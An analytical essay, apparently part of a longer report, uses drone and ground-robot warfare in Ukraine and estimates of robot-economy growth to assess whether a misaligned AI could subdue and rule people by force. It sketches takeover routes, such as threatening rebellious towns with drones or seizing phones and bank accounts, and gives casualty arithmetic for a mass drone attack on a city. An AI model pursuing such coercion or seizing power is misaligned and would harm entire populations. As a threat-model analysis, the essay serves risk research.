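The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence of what drones and ground robots can do to people who resist. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the two sides have used millions of drones, and more recently thousands of ground robots, against people who shoot at them, hide from them and jam their control signals. Russia and Ukraine have built machines for combat, whereas hijacked civilian robots would make poor soldiers because most carry no weapons and their owners can switch them off.

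Humans control nearly all of the drones and ground robots in Ukraine, so the war doesn't test how well an AI would command them. Most of the figures come from Ukraine's government, which has a reason to advertise how well drones work because it is asking its allies to pay for more.

### Output and casualties

Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 differ by about a factor of two. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that the country makes 10 million a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Independent analysts estimate about 4 million in 2025 and 5 or 6 million in 2026 (TechRadar, *'More than any other country in the world'*, 2026). Part of the gap may arise because Zelensky's figure is what the factories could make, not what they do make. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions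 de drones* describes the 10 million as capacity.

Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to produce 8 or 9 million FPV (first-person view) drones alone in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The pilot of an FPV drone sees through its camera and usually steers it into the target, where it explodes. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) puts Russia's output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, but this estimate comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

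Ukraine says its drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October 2026, with between 26,000 and 34,000 casualties in each full month (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties*, 2026). Units film each hit, and Brave1, a state-backed technology cluster, checks the recordings. Verified hits earn points that units can exchange for more equipment, which gives them a reason to film every hit and to claim as many as they can.

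In September, drones caused 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian casualties that Ukraine reported, or 71%, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Oleksiy Melnyk, an analyst at the Razumkov Center in Kyiv, puts the share at 70 to 80% in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). The 95% given by former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov is a share of strikes, according to Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. A strike can hit an empty truck and cause no casualties, so his figure is compatible with the lower ones.

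Ukraine's count of total Russian casualties has some outside support. A NATO official told journalists that Russia had lost 455,000 soldiers, dead and wounded, in 2026, according to Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026). Ukraine's count to the end of November is 449,404, which includes the missing, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026). Neither total shows how many of these soldiers were hit by drones, so the 70% figure still depends on Ukraine's own records.

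The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that only 10 to 20% of FPV drones reach their targets under ordinary remote control, so crews often need eight or nine drones per target, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). We can roughly check this against drone production. By July, Fedorov claimed more than 800,000 verified hits for the year. If Ukraine built 2.5 to 3 million drones in the first half of 2026, that is one hit for every three or four drones. This is better than CSIS's rate partly because larger bomber drones can return to base and attack again. If Zelensky's output figure is right, the rate would be one in six.

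### Ground robots as porters

Drones have made it very dangerous to move near the front. They find and hit most vehicles within about 20 kilometres of it, an area soldiers call the kill zone. By September Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. It went back to armoured vehicles in one sector in November, and the Ukrainian corps there reported higher Russian losses as a result.

Ukraine increasingly uses wheeled and tracked robots to bring food and ammunition to the soldiers in this zone and carry out the wounded. It contracted 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, and Zelensky wants factories to produce 50,000 by the end of the year, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026)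 reports that robots completed 7,511 missions in January and 31,398 in October.

The great majority of these missions are supply runs. Farr (2026) writes in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* that about 19 of every 20 tasks involve supplies or evacuation in the units that use the most robots. Artan, a special operations unit, says its robots rescued 45 soldiers and delivered 41 tonnes of supplies over the summer. But London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) notes that the unit didn't disclose how many robots it used, so we can't work out how long the robots survived.

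In November 2025, army medics drove a robot 64 kilometres to fetch a badly wounded soldier who had been trapped in an occupied village for more than a month. A drone dropped a munition on the robot on the way back, but its armoured capsule protected him. Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* reports that the whole trip took just under six hours.

### Positions taken without infantry

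Armed ground robots are less common, but they have reportedly captured positions and prisoners. In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers put their hands up and followed orders from ground robots and drones, with no Ukrainian soldier in sight and the pilot miles away. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the unit, told CNN that nobody had fired a shot and that this was the first time robots had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) note in *'Robots don't bleed'* that the claim is hard to corroborate.

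In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a position without Ukrainian losses after its defenders surrendered, which he also called a first. Officials didn't say where it happened, and nobody could verify it independently, according to Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026). The competing claims to a first suggest some caution about the publicity, but a surrender to machines is plausible, since a soldier with a drone overhead and an armed robot outside has few other options.

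Two more reports come from May. According to News Anyway, Ukrainian National Guard troops near Kupiansk cleared a fortified position using only machines. 24tv.ua's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* describes three robots from the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacking a shelter. One drew the defenders' attention while another brought up 300 kilograms of explosives.

The largest reported robot assault seems to have failed. Russian channels say that on 28 October, near Lyman, Ukraine sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions. Eighteen carried two anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were packed with explosives. The Russians say they spotted the robots and stopped them with bombs dropped from the air and with FPV drones, which are cheaper and faster than the ground robots. As of 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed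 the attack, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026).

Robots did better as part of a larger force. During Operation Vivaldi in the same area, Ukrainian operators fired grenade launchers from robots and then blew the robots up inside Russian fortifications. Heavy drones carried other robots behind Russian lines, a tactic that Udinmwen (2026) also describes in *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*. Ukraine says it recovered 277 square kilometres in the whole operation, but jamming teams and soldiers, including the Artan unit, also took part, so the robots were only partly responsible for the gain.

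Holding a position is harder than capturing one. In late 2025, a Ukrainian corps said that a single robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that the robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. Kirichenko argues that drones can't replace infantry. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry support.

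These cases show that robots can compel people as well as kill them, which matters for an AI takeover. But in Ukraine, human guards take charge of the prisoners afterwards.

### The people and parts behind each machine

Attacks "without infantry" still need people. A ground robot's driver sees through a camera close to the ground, so a second operator usually flies a reconnaissance drone above the robot. If each robot in the Lyman attack had its own driver, the assault needed 28 drivers as well as drone pilots. Someone also had to load 36 anti-tank launchers beforehand. An FPV drone crew typically has a pilot, a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives.

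Zinkevych wanted machines to replace a third of the infantry in 2026. That would move many soldiers out of the most dangerous places, but some of them would then drive, charge or repair the machines. A commander quoted by News Anyway says robots let fewer soldiers do the same work, with humans still providing judgement and control.

The radio link is another weak point. Focus' *Без единого пехотинца* describes a typical ground-robot system as a robot, a control station, a signal repeater and communications equipment. Hills and trees block the signal to a machine on the ground more than to one in the air. According to tportal's *Ukrajina u ovome debelo tuče Rusiju*, Russia's Uran-9, a large armed robot tested in Syria, could operate only 300 to 500 metres from its controllers in built-up areas. Even within that range, the link sometimes dropped for up to an hour and a half, tportal reports.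 Newer robots make much longer trips. Kirichenko considers ground robots harder to jam than aerial drones, but 24tv.ua describes jamming as the main obstacle to larger robot assaults.

Drones and ground robots also need batteries. As units scatter and dig in to escape drones, they need more batteries, jammers and building materials, and deliveries become harder, explains Farr, who draws on Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). Robots now carry many of these deliveries, so part of the robot force supplies the rest. Farr advises other armies to buy radio links and repair capacity before armed robots.

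Many of the motors, batteries, cameras and magnets in these drones come from China, which supplies both sides and tightened its export controls on some drone parts in 2024. Ukraine has built factories to make some of these parts itself, but it can still run short of a small component even though it makes millions of drones.

Ground robot losses are heavy. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim that its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, more than 10 a day. The official count is not very precise, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) gave only 3,220 for the entire war. This lower total may leave out robots that Russia could repair.

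An AI commander could take over some of the human work but not all of it:

| Job | Who does it now | Could software alone do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying or driving | Remote pilots, with onboard software on some drones | Mostly, if the link holds or the machine carries enough computing power |
| Choosing targets | Almost always people | Probably, with mistakes |
| Loading explosives and changing batteries | Crews near the front | No |
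| Setting up antennas and repeaters | Soldiers, sometimes with drones | Only in part |
| Repairing damage | Field workshops | No |

If software could fly every drone with an expert's skill, an army would no longer have to train a pilot for each one. The remaining jobs are manual, so an AI would have to find people to do them or build a second kind of robot to look after the drones.

### Jammers, nets and interceptors

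Both armies have had years to learn how to stop drones. One way is to jam the link between a drone and its pilot, which usually makes the drone miss or crash. Both sides have responded with drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. The cable adds weight and can snag, but Kirichenko says these drones have extended the kill zone far behind the Ukrainian front line.

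Soldiers also hang nets over roads and trenches. A net can tangle a drone's propellers or set off its charge too early. Nets are cheap but protect only what is underneath, and a pilot can look for a gap or use one drone to blow a hole for the next.

Much of the defence against drones now comes from other drones. Ukraine builds fast interceptors that chase reconnaissance and attack drones, and it detects incoming drones with Zvook, a network of microphones. According to CSIS, each Zvook station costs about $500, can hear a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away and raises the alarm within 12 seconds. The network covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres, about a thirtieth of the country. Ukraine claims to have destroyed 620,013 Russian drones since 2022, including 597 on 24 November 2026.

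Soldiers have also changed how they move. Russian assault groups once numbered in the dozens and now often consist of a few soldiers, according to Firsov. This makes it harder to kill many of them at once, but also harder for them to capture anything.

Drones still cause most of the casualties despite the defences against them. The defences have raised the number of drones needed for each hit, so the attacker has to keep producing them in huge quantities.

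### How much autonomy changes

Software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight defeats jamming, one of these defences, because the drone no longer needs its radio link at that point. CSIS found that such software raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so hitting a target often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. One company sells a suitable module for $50 to $100. The most widely used system can follow a target moving at 80 kilometres an hour.

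However, someone still has to get the drone close to its target, because the software can recognise a tank or a soldier only from about one kilometre away in combat, or two in good conditions. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, meaning weapons that find, choose and attack targets without human help. The Russian V2U may be an exception, since McAuliffe says it apparently chooses its own targets. Of the roughly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, 10,000 (0.5%) had AI features, and the share was reportedly still small in 2026.

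Ground robots are further from full autonomy than drones. In an all-robot attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, human operators controlled the machines manually from a distance. According to 24tv.ua, robots dropped behind Russian lines in 2026 drive themselves towards targets that a person has chosen. Driving over mud and rubble is also harder than flying over it.

If drones could finish their missions alone, cutting their connection to a distant AI would no longer stop an attack already under way. People could still prevent the next attack by striking the sites used to charge, arm and launch the drones.

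### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

People argued about small killer drones well before the full-scale war. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to kill people, including politicians and students, with tiny explosive charges. Russell's central argument was that weapons that need no human supervisor let a few people kill as many others as they can afford drones for, whereas every rifle needs someone to hold it. He later said that a single shipping container could hold a million such drones.

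Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, replied in IEEE Spectrum a month after the film came out. He thought governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, and that terrorists would struggle to obtain thousands of them and coordinate an attack. He also argued that defences already existed or were in development, and that even chicken wire could stop a drone that small.

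The war supports Russell's claims about the cost and lethality of drones. Cheap drones have killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of people, and a module that costs less than a pair of good boots can replace much of a pilot's skill. The nets over Ukrainian roads are a real version of Scharre's chicken wire, but drones still cause about 70% of Russian casualties. A city would be much harder to cover than a road.

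Ukraine reached these numbers with human crews and a very large industry, so Russell's explanation for mass killing, that the weapons work without supervisors, doesn't fit this war. Autonomy has so far helped mostly at the end of the flight. Removing the pilots would make it easier to use many more drones at once, as Russell feared, but nobody has yet shown this on anything like the scale in the film.

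Scharre's doubts about logistics have held up better. The drones that do most of the killing are much bigger than the ones in the film. If a loaded FPV drone weighs 3 kilograms, a million weigh 3,000 tonnes, and each needs a charged battery and a live explosive. A state at war can handle this, but a small group would find it very hard to do in secret.

A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to hunt civilians in and around the city of Kherson. The attacks had killed roughly 150 civilians in less than a year, far fewer than the destruction of a city would kill. But human pilots flew those drones, and Russia needed most of its drones elsewhere, so we can infer little from the death toll about what would happen if an attacker sent everything it had at an unprepared city on the same day.

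Such a surprise attack remains the most worrying version of Russell's argument. If no two drones hit the same person, a million drones could strike 100,000 to 200,000 people at a hit rate of 10 to 20%, and 700,000 to 800,000 at 70 to 80%. Several such attacks would do damage on the scale of a great war. Survivors would then scatter, stay indoors, hang nets and attack the launch sites, as soldiers in Ukraine have done.

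### From a front to a country

We can use the reported figures to estimate how much industry it takes to produce these results. If Ukraine builds 5.5 million drones in 2026, the middle of the analysts' range, its output per Russian casualty over the first ten months is

$$\frac{5.5\ \text{million} \times \frac{10}{12}}{302{,}000} \approx 15\ \text{drones}.$$

Using Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones a year, the ratio is about 28. Many of those drones scouted, intercepted other drones, or attacked vehicles, so the ratio measures the whole drone effort, not the accuracy of a single drone.

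The effort has worked at the front. According to Western governments' data cited in LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), Russia has almost lost the ability to advance, and Ukraine has retaken 875 square kilometres in ten months. That is less than 1% of the roughly 115,000 square kilometres of Ukraine that Russia occupies, and at the same pace, retaking the rest would take more than a century. But fronts can collapse suddenly, as Russia's did near Kharkiv in September 2022, when Ukraine recovered thousands of square kilometres in under two weeks.

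Russia has not run out of soldiers either. NATO puts Russian recruitment in 2026 at about 415,000 and casualties at 455,000. That would shrink the army by about 40,000 soldiers, and Ukraine built more than 100 drones for each of them. Artillery and infantry also caused some of the casualties.

Subduing a country would require far more machines on the ground. In 1995 James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, found that the most difficult campaigns to restore order had needed about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 30 million people, that is

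$$30\ \text{million} \times \frac{20}{1{,}000} = 600{,}000\ \text{guards},$$

or 12 times as many robots as Ukraine hopes to build in 2026, if one robot could replace one soldier. If each needed a service visit every 48 hours, like the robot that held its position for 45 days, someone would have to make 300,000 visits a day. Ukraine's ground robots averaged about 1,000 missions of all kinds a day in their record month.

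An AI might need fewer guards if it controlled phones, cameras and bank accounts, or if local police obeyed it. It could also threaten to destroy any town that rebelled, which would take drones rather than guards. But it would need to keep replacing those drones for as long as it wanted people to obey.

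## How fast a robot army could be manufactured

Ukraine hopes to build 50,000 ground robots in 2026. Policing a country of 30 million might take more than ten times as many, and people would still have to charge, load and repair these robots. An AI that wanted to rule for long, or to do without human workers, would need far more machines, including some that could build and repair the others. How soon it could get them depends on how quickly the number of robots can double and how much of the work people are willing to do.

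### The robots people make now

Most working robots outside the home are arms fixed to factory floors. Companies installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number at work rose by 9%, or about 410,000, to 5 million, slightly more than double the number seven years earlier. These figures imply that nearly 200,000 robots left service in 2025, but that result depends on IFR's assumption that a robot works for about 12 years, which it uses to estimate how many are still running.

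Humanoid output is much smaller but growing much faster. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese manufacturers. Counterpoint's figure is almost four times its total for the same months of 2025. By the end of September, Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The counts disagree partly because they define humanoids differently. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) explains that IFR left out robots shorter than 140 centimetres, so it counted about 7,000 humanoids for 2025, about a third of the 20,000 in the estimate used earlier.

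Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. To reach 90,000 by Counterpoint's count, they would have to ship about 52,000 in the last three months of 2026, more than three times as many as in the previous three months.

Few of these robots do much useful work. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies collecting data to train AI models. Carmakers were testing a few, or at most a few dozen, in each plant. Most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from places like theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still at the trial stage, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6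 万台* (2026).

Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, shipped about three-quarters of that quarter's humanoids. Chinese manufacturers made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). An AI that wanted many humanoids soon would therefore depend on a few companies under one government.

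Humanoid prices vary widely. Unitree sells its small G1 for around $13,500. UBTech earned $87.6 million from 921 full-size humanoids and related services in the first half of 2026, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026), so its average price was at most about $95,000. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its Optimus, but Elon Musk has said that almost all of the robot's parts are new and have no supply chain yet, according to the Bulgarian site Taralej. Even at $95,000 each, a million humanoids would cost $95 billion, less than a tenth of the trillion dollars that Lee imagined an AI having. The AI would have more trouble finding manufacturers able to build that many. There is also little evidence about how long humanoids last, since most are less than two years old.

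### AI-directed workers, robot factories and tiny machines

Growth could become much faster once AI can do the thinking that physical work requires. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages of such growth. Both work at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, and they call their paper a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what they do, tells them how to do it better and coordinates them with everyone else. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, without any new robots:

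| Change | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | In mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

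Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down to 10. But the factors probably overlap, since a well-run firm is productive partly because it has good workers. Machines also limit what people can do. Even a perfectly instructed crew can't pour steel faster than the furnace melts it. A tenfold gain therefore looks optimistic, though a doubling or tripling would still be a huge change. A digital-only system could in principle run this stage if people let it watch them all day and followed its instructions. They might do that for an employer, but few would for an AI they knew to be hostile.

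In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and more factories. One factory might make motors and another the machine tools that cut the motor parts. Together, the factories would reproduce the whole system, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added about half as much value as its buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because robots could work day and night under expert direction.

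The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that never stopped working and matched the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to about a year because the world can't build new factories every five months. They give this method less weight than the first. They also put the initial doubling time at around a year in one passage and "a few years" in another. The most recent doubling of the world's industrial robots took about six years.

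After that, they expect growth to speed up, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They estimate that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before the doubling time halved.

The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build things. Small things reproduce faster. Some bacteria can double in hours, and fruit flies, which have brains, in days. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. This would lead to the same microscopic machines that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but after years of industrial growth rather than after a few orders to a laboratory.

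The calculation behind the fastest speeds is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond any real data. It extends the learning trend until there are 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times as many as people had made by 2025. The cautious version gives a doubling time of a few days. The most aggressive version gives less than a second, which is impossible for anything with a motor.

### An economy that builds its own workers

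Damon Binder, a physicist who works for the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who made the earlier argument about hundreds of millions of AI copies, started the project. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work, including by operating robots, and that no other technology improves.

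Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to predict US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's main tables cover 402 US industries in 2017. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses for each dollar of aluminium. Other tables show what buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

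If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate, the economy's output for a year goes to three uses. It provides materials, replaces worn-out capital, and adds new capital:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Here $x$ lists each industry's output, and $g$ is the growth rate. $A$, $D$ and $K$ are tables of the material, replacement capital and total capital each industry needs per dollar of output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that maximizes $g$.

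With only one good, the calculation is simple. Imagine a machine whose only product is copies of itself. A hundred of these machines make 80 more in a year, after paying for their materials, and 10 wear out. The stock grows to 170, so at this pace it doubles in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.7} \approx 1.3\ \text{years}.$$

If the owners put half of the new machines to work and trade the rest for food, houses and other goods, the stock grows to 130 in a year and takes 2.6 years to double. Halving the reinvestment cuts the yearly gain by more than half, from 70 machines to 30, because the owners have to replace 10 worn-out machines either way.

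Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of that output. Construction delays lengthen the one-year doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and because, unlike an automated economy, it can't manufacture workers to staff extra factories.

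The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, shows how Binder adds the cost of those workers. A $30,000 humanoid working nearly all the time replaces about four manual workers, and $425,000 of data-centre equipment provides the computing to replace more than a hundred workers of any kind. The computing figure is very uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the human brain's processing power that could be a hundred times too high or too low. After allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, Binder gets a doubling time between nine months and 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the machines run. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

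He writes that even tenfold costs for robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate, but his own figures suggest a larger effect. With factories keeping today's hours, the doubling time rises from about 1.2 years to just over two. That is still much faster growth than any economy has had so far.

The calculation depends much more on the assumption that robots can do every job. Binder says a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. On some household chores, today's robots take five times as long as a person and fail half the time. At that rate, the robot would have to work continuously for 60 weeks to pay for itself, even if it never broke down. Binder would answer that robots are slow and unreliable because they lack intelligence, a problem his argument assumes AI has solved.

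Running out of materials is less of a concern. Mining is only about 1% of US output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over. An economy that gave up fossil fuels to protect the climate would grow more slowly, with a doubling time closer to two years than one. A misaligned AI might not care about the climate and so might keep using fossil fuels, though its machines would have to work at higher temperatures.

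### The first four years

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already changed completely. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools and metals to grow that fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the change industry by industry, starting from the present US economy and keeping consumption at or above today's level.

Production of metal and machinery doubles within months, because these industries are small compared with what the new economy needs. Electricity production grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations are expensive to build. Binder uses the output of utilities, which is mostly electricity, as a rough measure of the whole economy. With today's working hours and no construction delays, that output doubles after 4.3 years and again less than two years later. Running every factory day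 and night shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four years.

Meanwhile the number of robots rises from almost nothing to more than 20 million by around the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run day and night. As a check, Binder cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

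These numbers are higher than a yearly doubling would produce. Going from 20,000 robots, roughly the number of humanoids shipped in 2025, to 100 million takes

$$\log_2 \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{20{,}000} \approx 12.3\ \text{doublings}.$$

The time this takes depends on the pace:

| Doubling time | From 20,000 to 1 million robots | From 20,000 to 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 years | 6.1 years |
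| 1 year | 5.6 years | 12.3 years |
| 2 years | 11.3 years | 24.6 years |
| 6 years | 34 years | 74 years |

Humanoid robot shipments have recently been doubling about every six months, but from a very low base and largely for entertainment and research. The last doubling of industrial robots took about six years.

In Binder's model, the number of robots grows from 20,000 to 20 million in four years, which means doubling about every five months. Robots that made each other at the yearly pace couldn't grow that fast. The existing economy makes it possible, because a humanoid needs motors, metal, batteries and electronics much like those in a car. If each robot weighed 70 kilograms, 100 million would weigh about as much as 5 million cars, and the world makes many times that number of cars every year. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He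 thinks the number of people working in factories might rise during the boom, so robot numbers would grow fastest while human workers were helping the most.

Even a small investment could eventually change the whole economy. In a simpler version of the model, investors put only 0.1% of GDP a year into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about twelve years. In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is around $30 billion a year, which a very successful company or a rich AI could afford. The twelve-year estimate assumes that the robot economy can buy whatever it needs from people during that time and that nobody stops it.

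### Breakdowns, clumsy hands and slow customers

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee doubts that the necessary robots will exist soon. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots, because working machines can take years to become common. When Lee visited Starship, whose small robots deliver food along pavements, he thought the robots would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Similarly, Waymo has working driverless taxis but will need years to replace most human-driven taxis.

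This estimate is closer to the others than it sounds. Growing from 20,000 good robots to 100 million in 10 to 20 years means doubling every 10 to 20 months, close to what Davidson, Hadshar and Binder expect. Lee agrees with Cotra that costs fall fairly predictably once manufacturers have a good design and start scaling it up. They disagree more about when that scale-up will start, because Lee doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to count. AgiBot, which has made 20,000 robots, told Global Times that building a prototype, designing for mass production and setting up supply chains and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

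Lee thinks repairs are a bigger problem than production, because a robot wouldn't be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. He also thinks that for most jobs a company will do better with a simple machine that does 90% of the work and a person who puts the box of parts next to it. The IFR also lists maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case among the obstacles to humanoids.

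Binder's model partly addresses this problem. US equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value each year, which corresponds to a working life of roughly five to ten years. Robots that wore out ten times as fast would last six months to a year. This would slow growth no more than making them ten times as expensive, which still left a doubling time of about two years. In an interview with Forethought, Binder also argues that a fast-growing economy would favor cheap, disposable infrastructure, since making something last 30 years adds little value if a much larger economy can replace it in five. But a robot that lasts a week would wear out before it had done much work. Durability could therefore be much worse than in ordinary machines without preventing an industrial explosion, though not as bad as in Lee's example.

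Human hands may be harder to match. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels while it works. A robot that learns from videos of people learns how their hands move, but not how hard they grip or when an object begins to slip. If he is right, robots won't develop skilled hands from more of the data companies now collect.

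Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s. But many hook users also have one good hand, and they can feel some of the force through the cable. Binder's stronger point is that jobs can be adapted to robots. For example, a robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if the drill is mounted on its arm. Lee accepts much of this and thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. But people would have to redesign machines throughout the economy, including in old power stations and mines.

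Touch sensors are also improving. AgiBot's hand-making spin-off, AgiLink, says it has produced more than 15,000 robotic hands and sells one with touch sensing over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. RoboSense (2026), another Chinese manufacturer, planned the first commercial deliveries of its touch sensors for September 2026. Both companies are advertising their own products, and robots may still use the sensors poorly. But Brooks's objection is partly that touch data is missing, and robots with these sensors could collect it.

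Chips are another possible bottleneck. A commenter on Binder's technical paper argues that semiconductor manufacturing is so complex, and new factories take so long to equip, that even unlimited spending might not double chip output every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital the economy would need, but he admits he hasn't studied the problem in detail. Older chips would be much easier to mass-produce than the most advanced ones. Robots can use older chips for many functions, though the AI directing them would run better on the newest.

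Binder thinks slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years at most. He expects AI workers to spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars or railways, because they could adapt to existing workplaces. This argument is more convincing for office work than for factories. A factory owner who wants a thousand robots still has to wait for someone to build them, get them certified and find space for the chargers.

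Another commenter asks who would buy everything, since people don't want a new car every other day and growth should stop once they have enough. The reply compares the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, which can keep growing whether or not the native animals want their products. The comparison fits a misaligned AI better than an ordinary company, because an AI building machines for its own use wouldn't need customers once those machines supplied everything it used. Until then, it would have to pay people for materials and parts.

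### If people stop helping

The estimates assume very different amounts of human help.

| Estimate | What people provide | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold output from AI-directed labour | All the physical work that existing machines don't do | Most production stops |
| Robots initially doubling in about a year | Existing factories and some of the labour | Growth is slower, or stops if robots can't do every essential job |
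| Binder's first four years | Machinery, materials and construction work | The robots lose most of their head start |
| Binder's yearly doubling | Nothing, once automation is complete | Growth continues unless people block or destroy it |
| Lee's 10 to 20 years | Investment, customers, permits and repairs | The estimate no longer applies |

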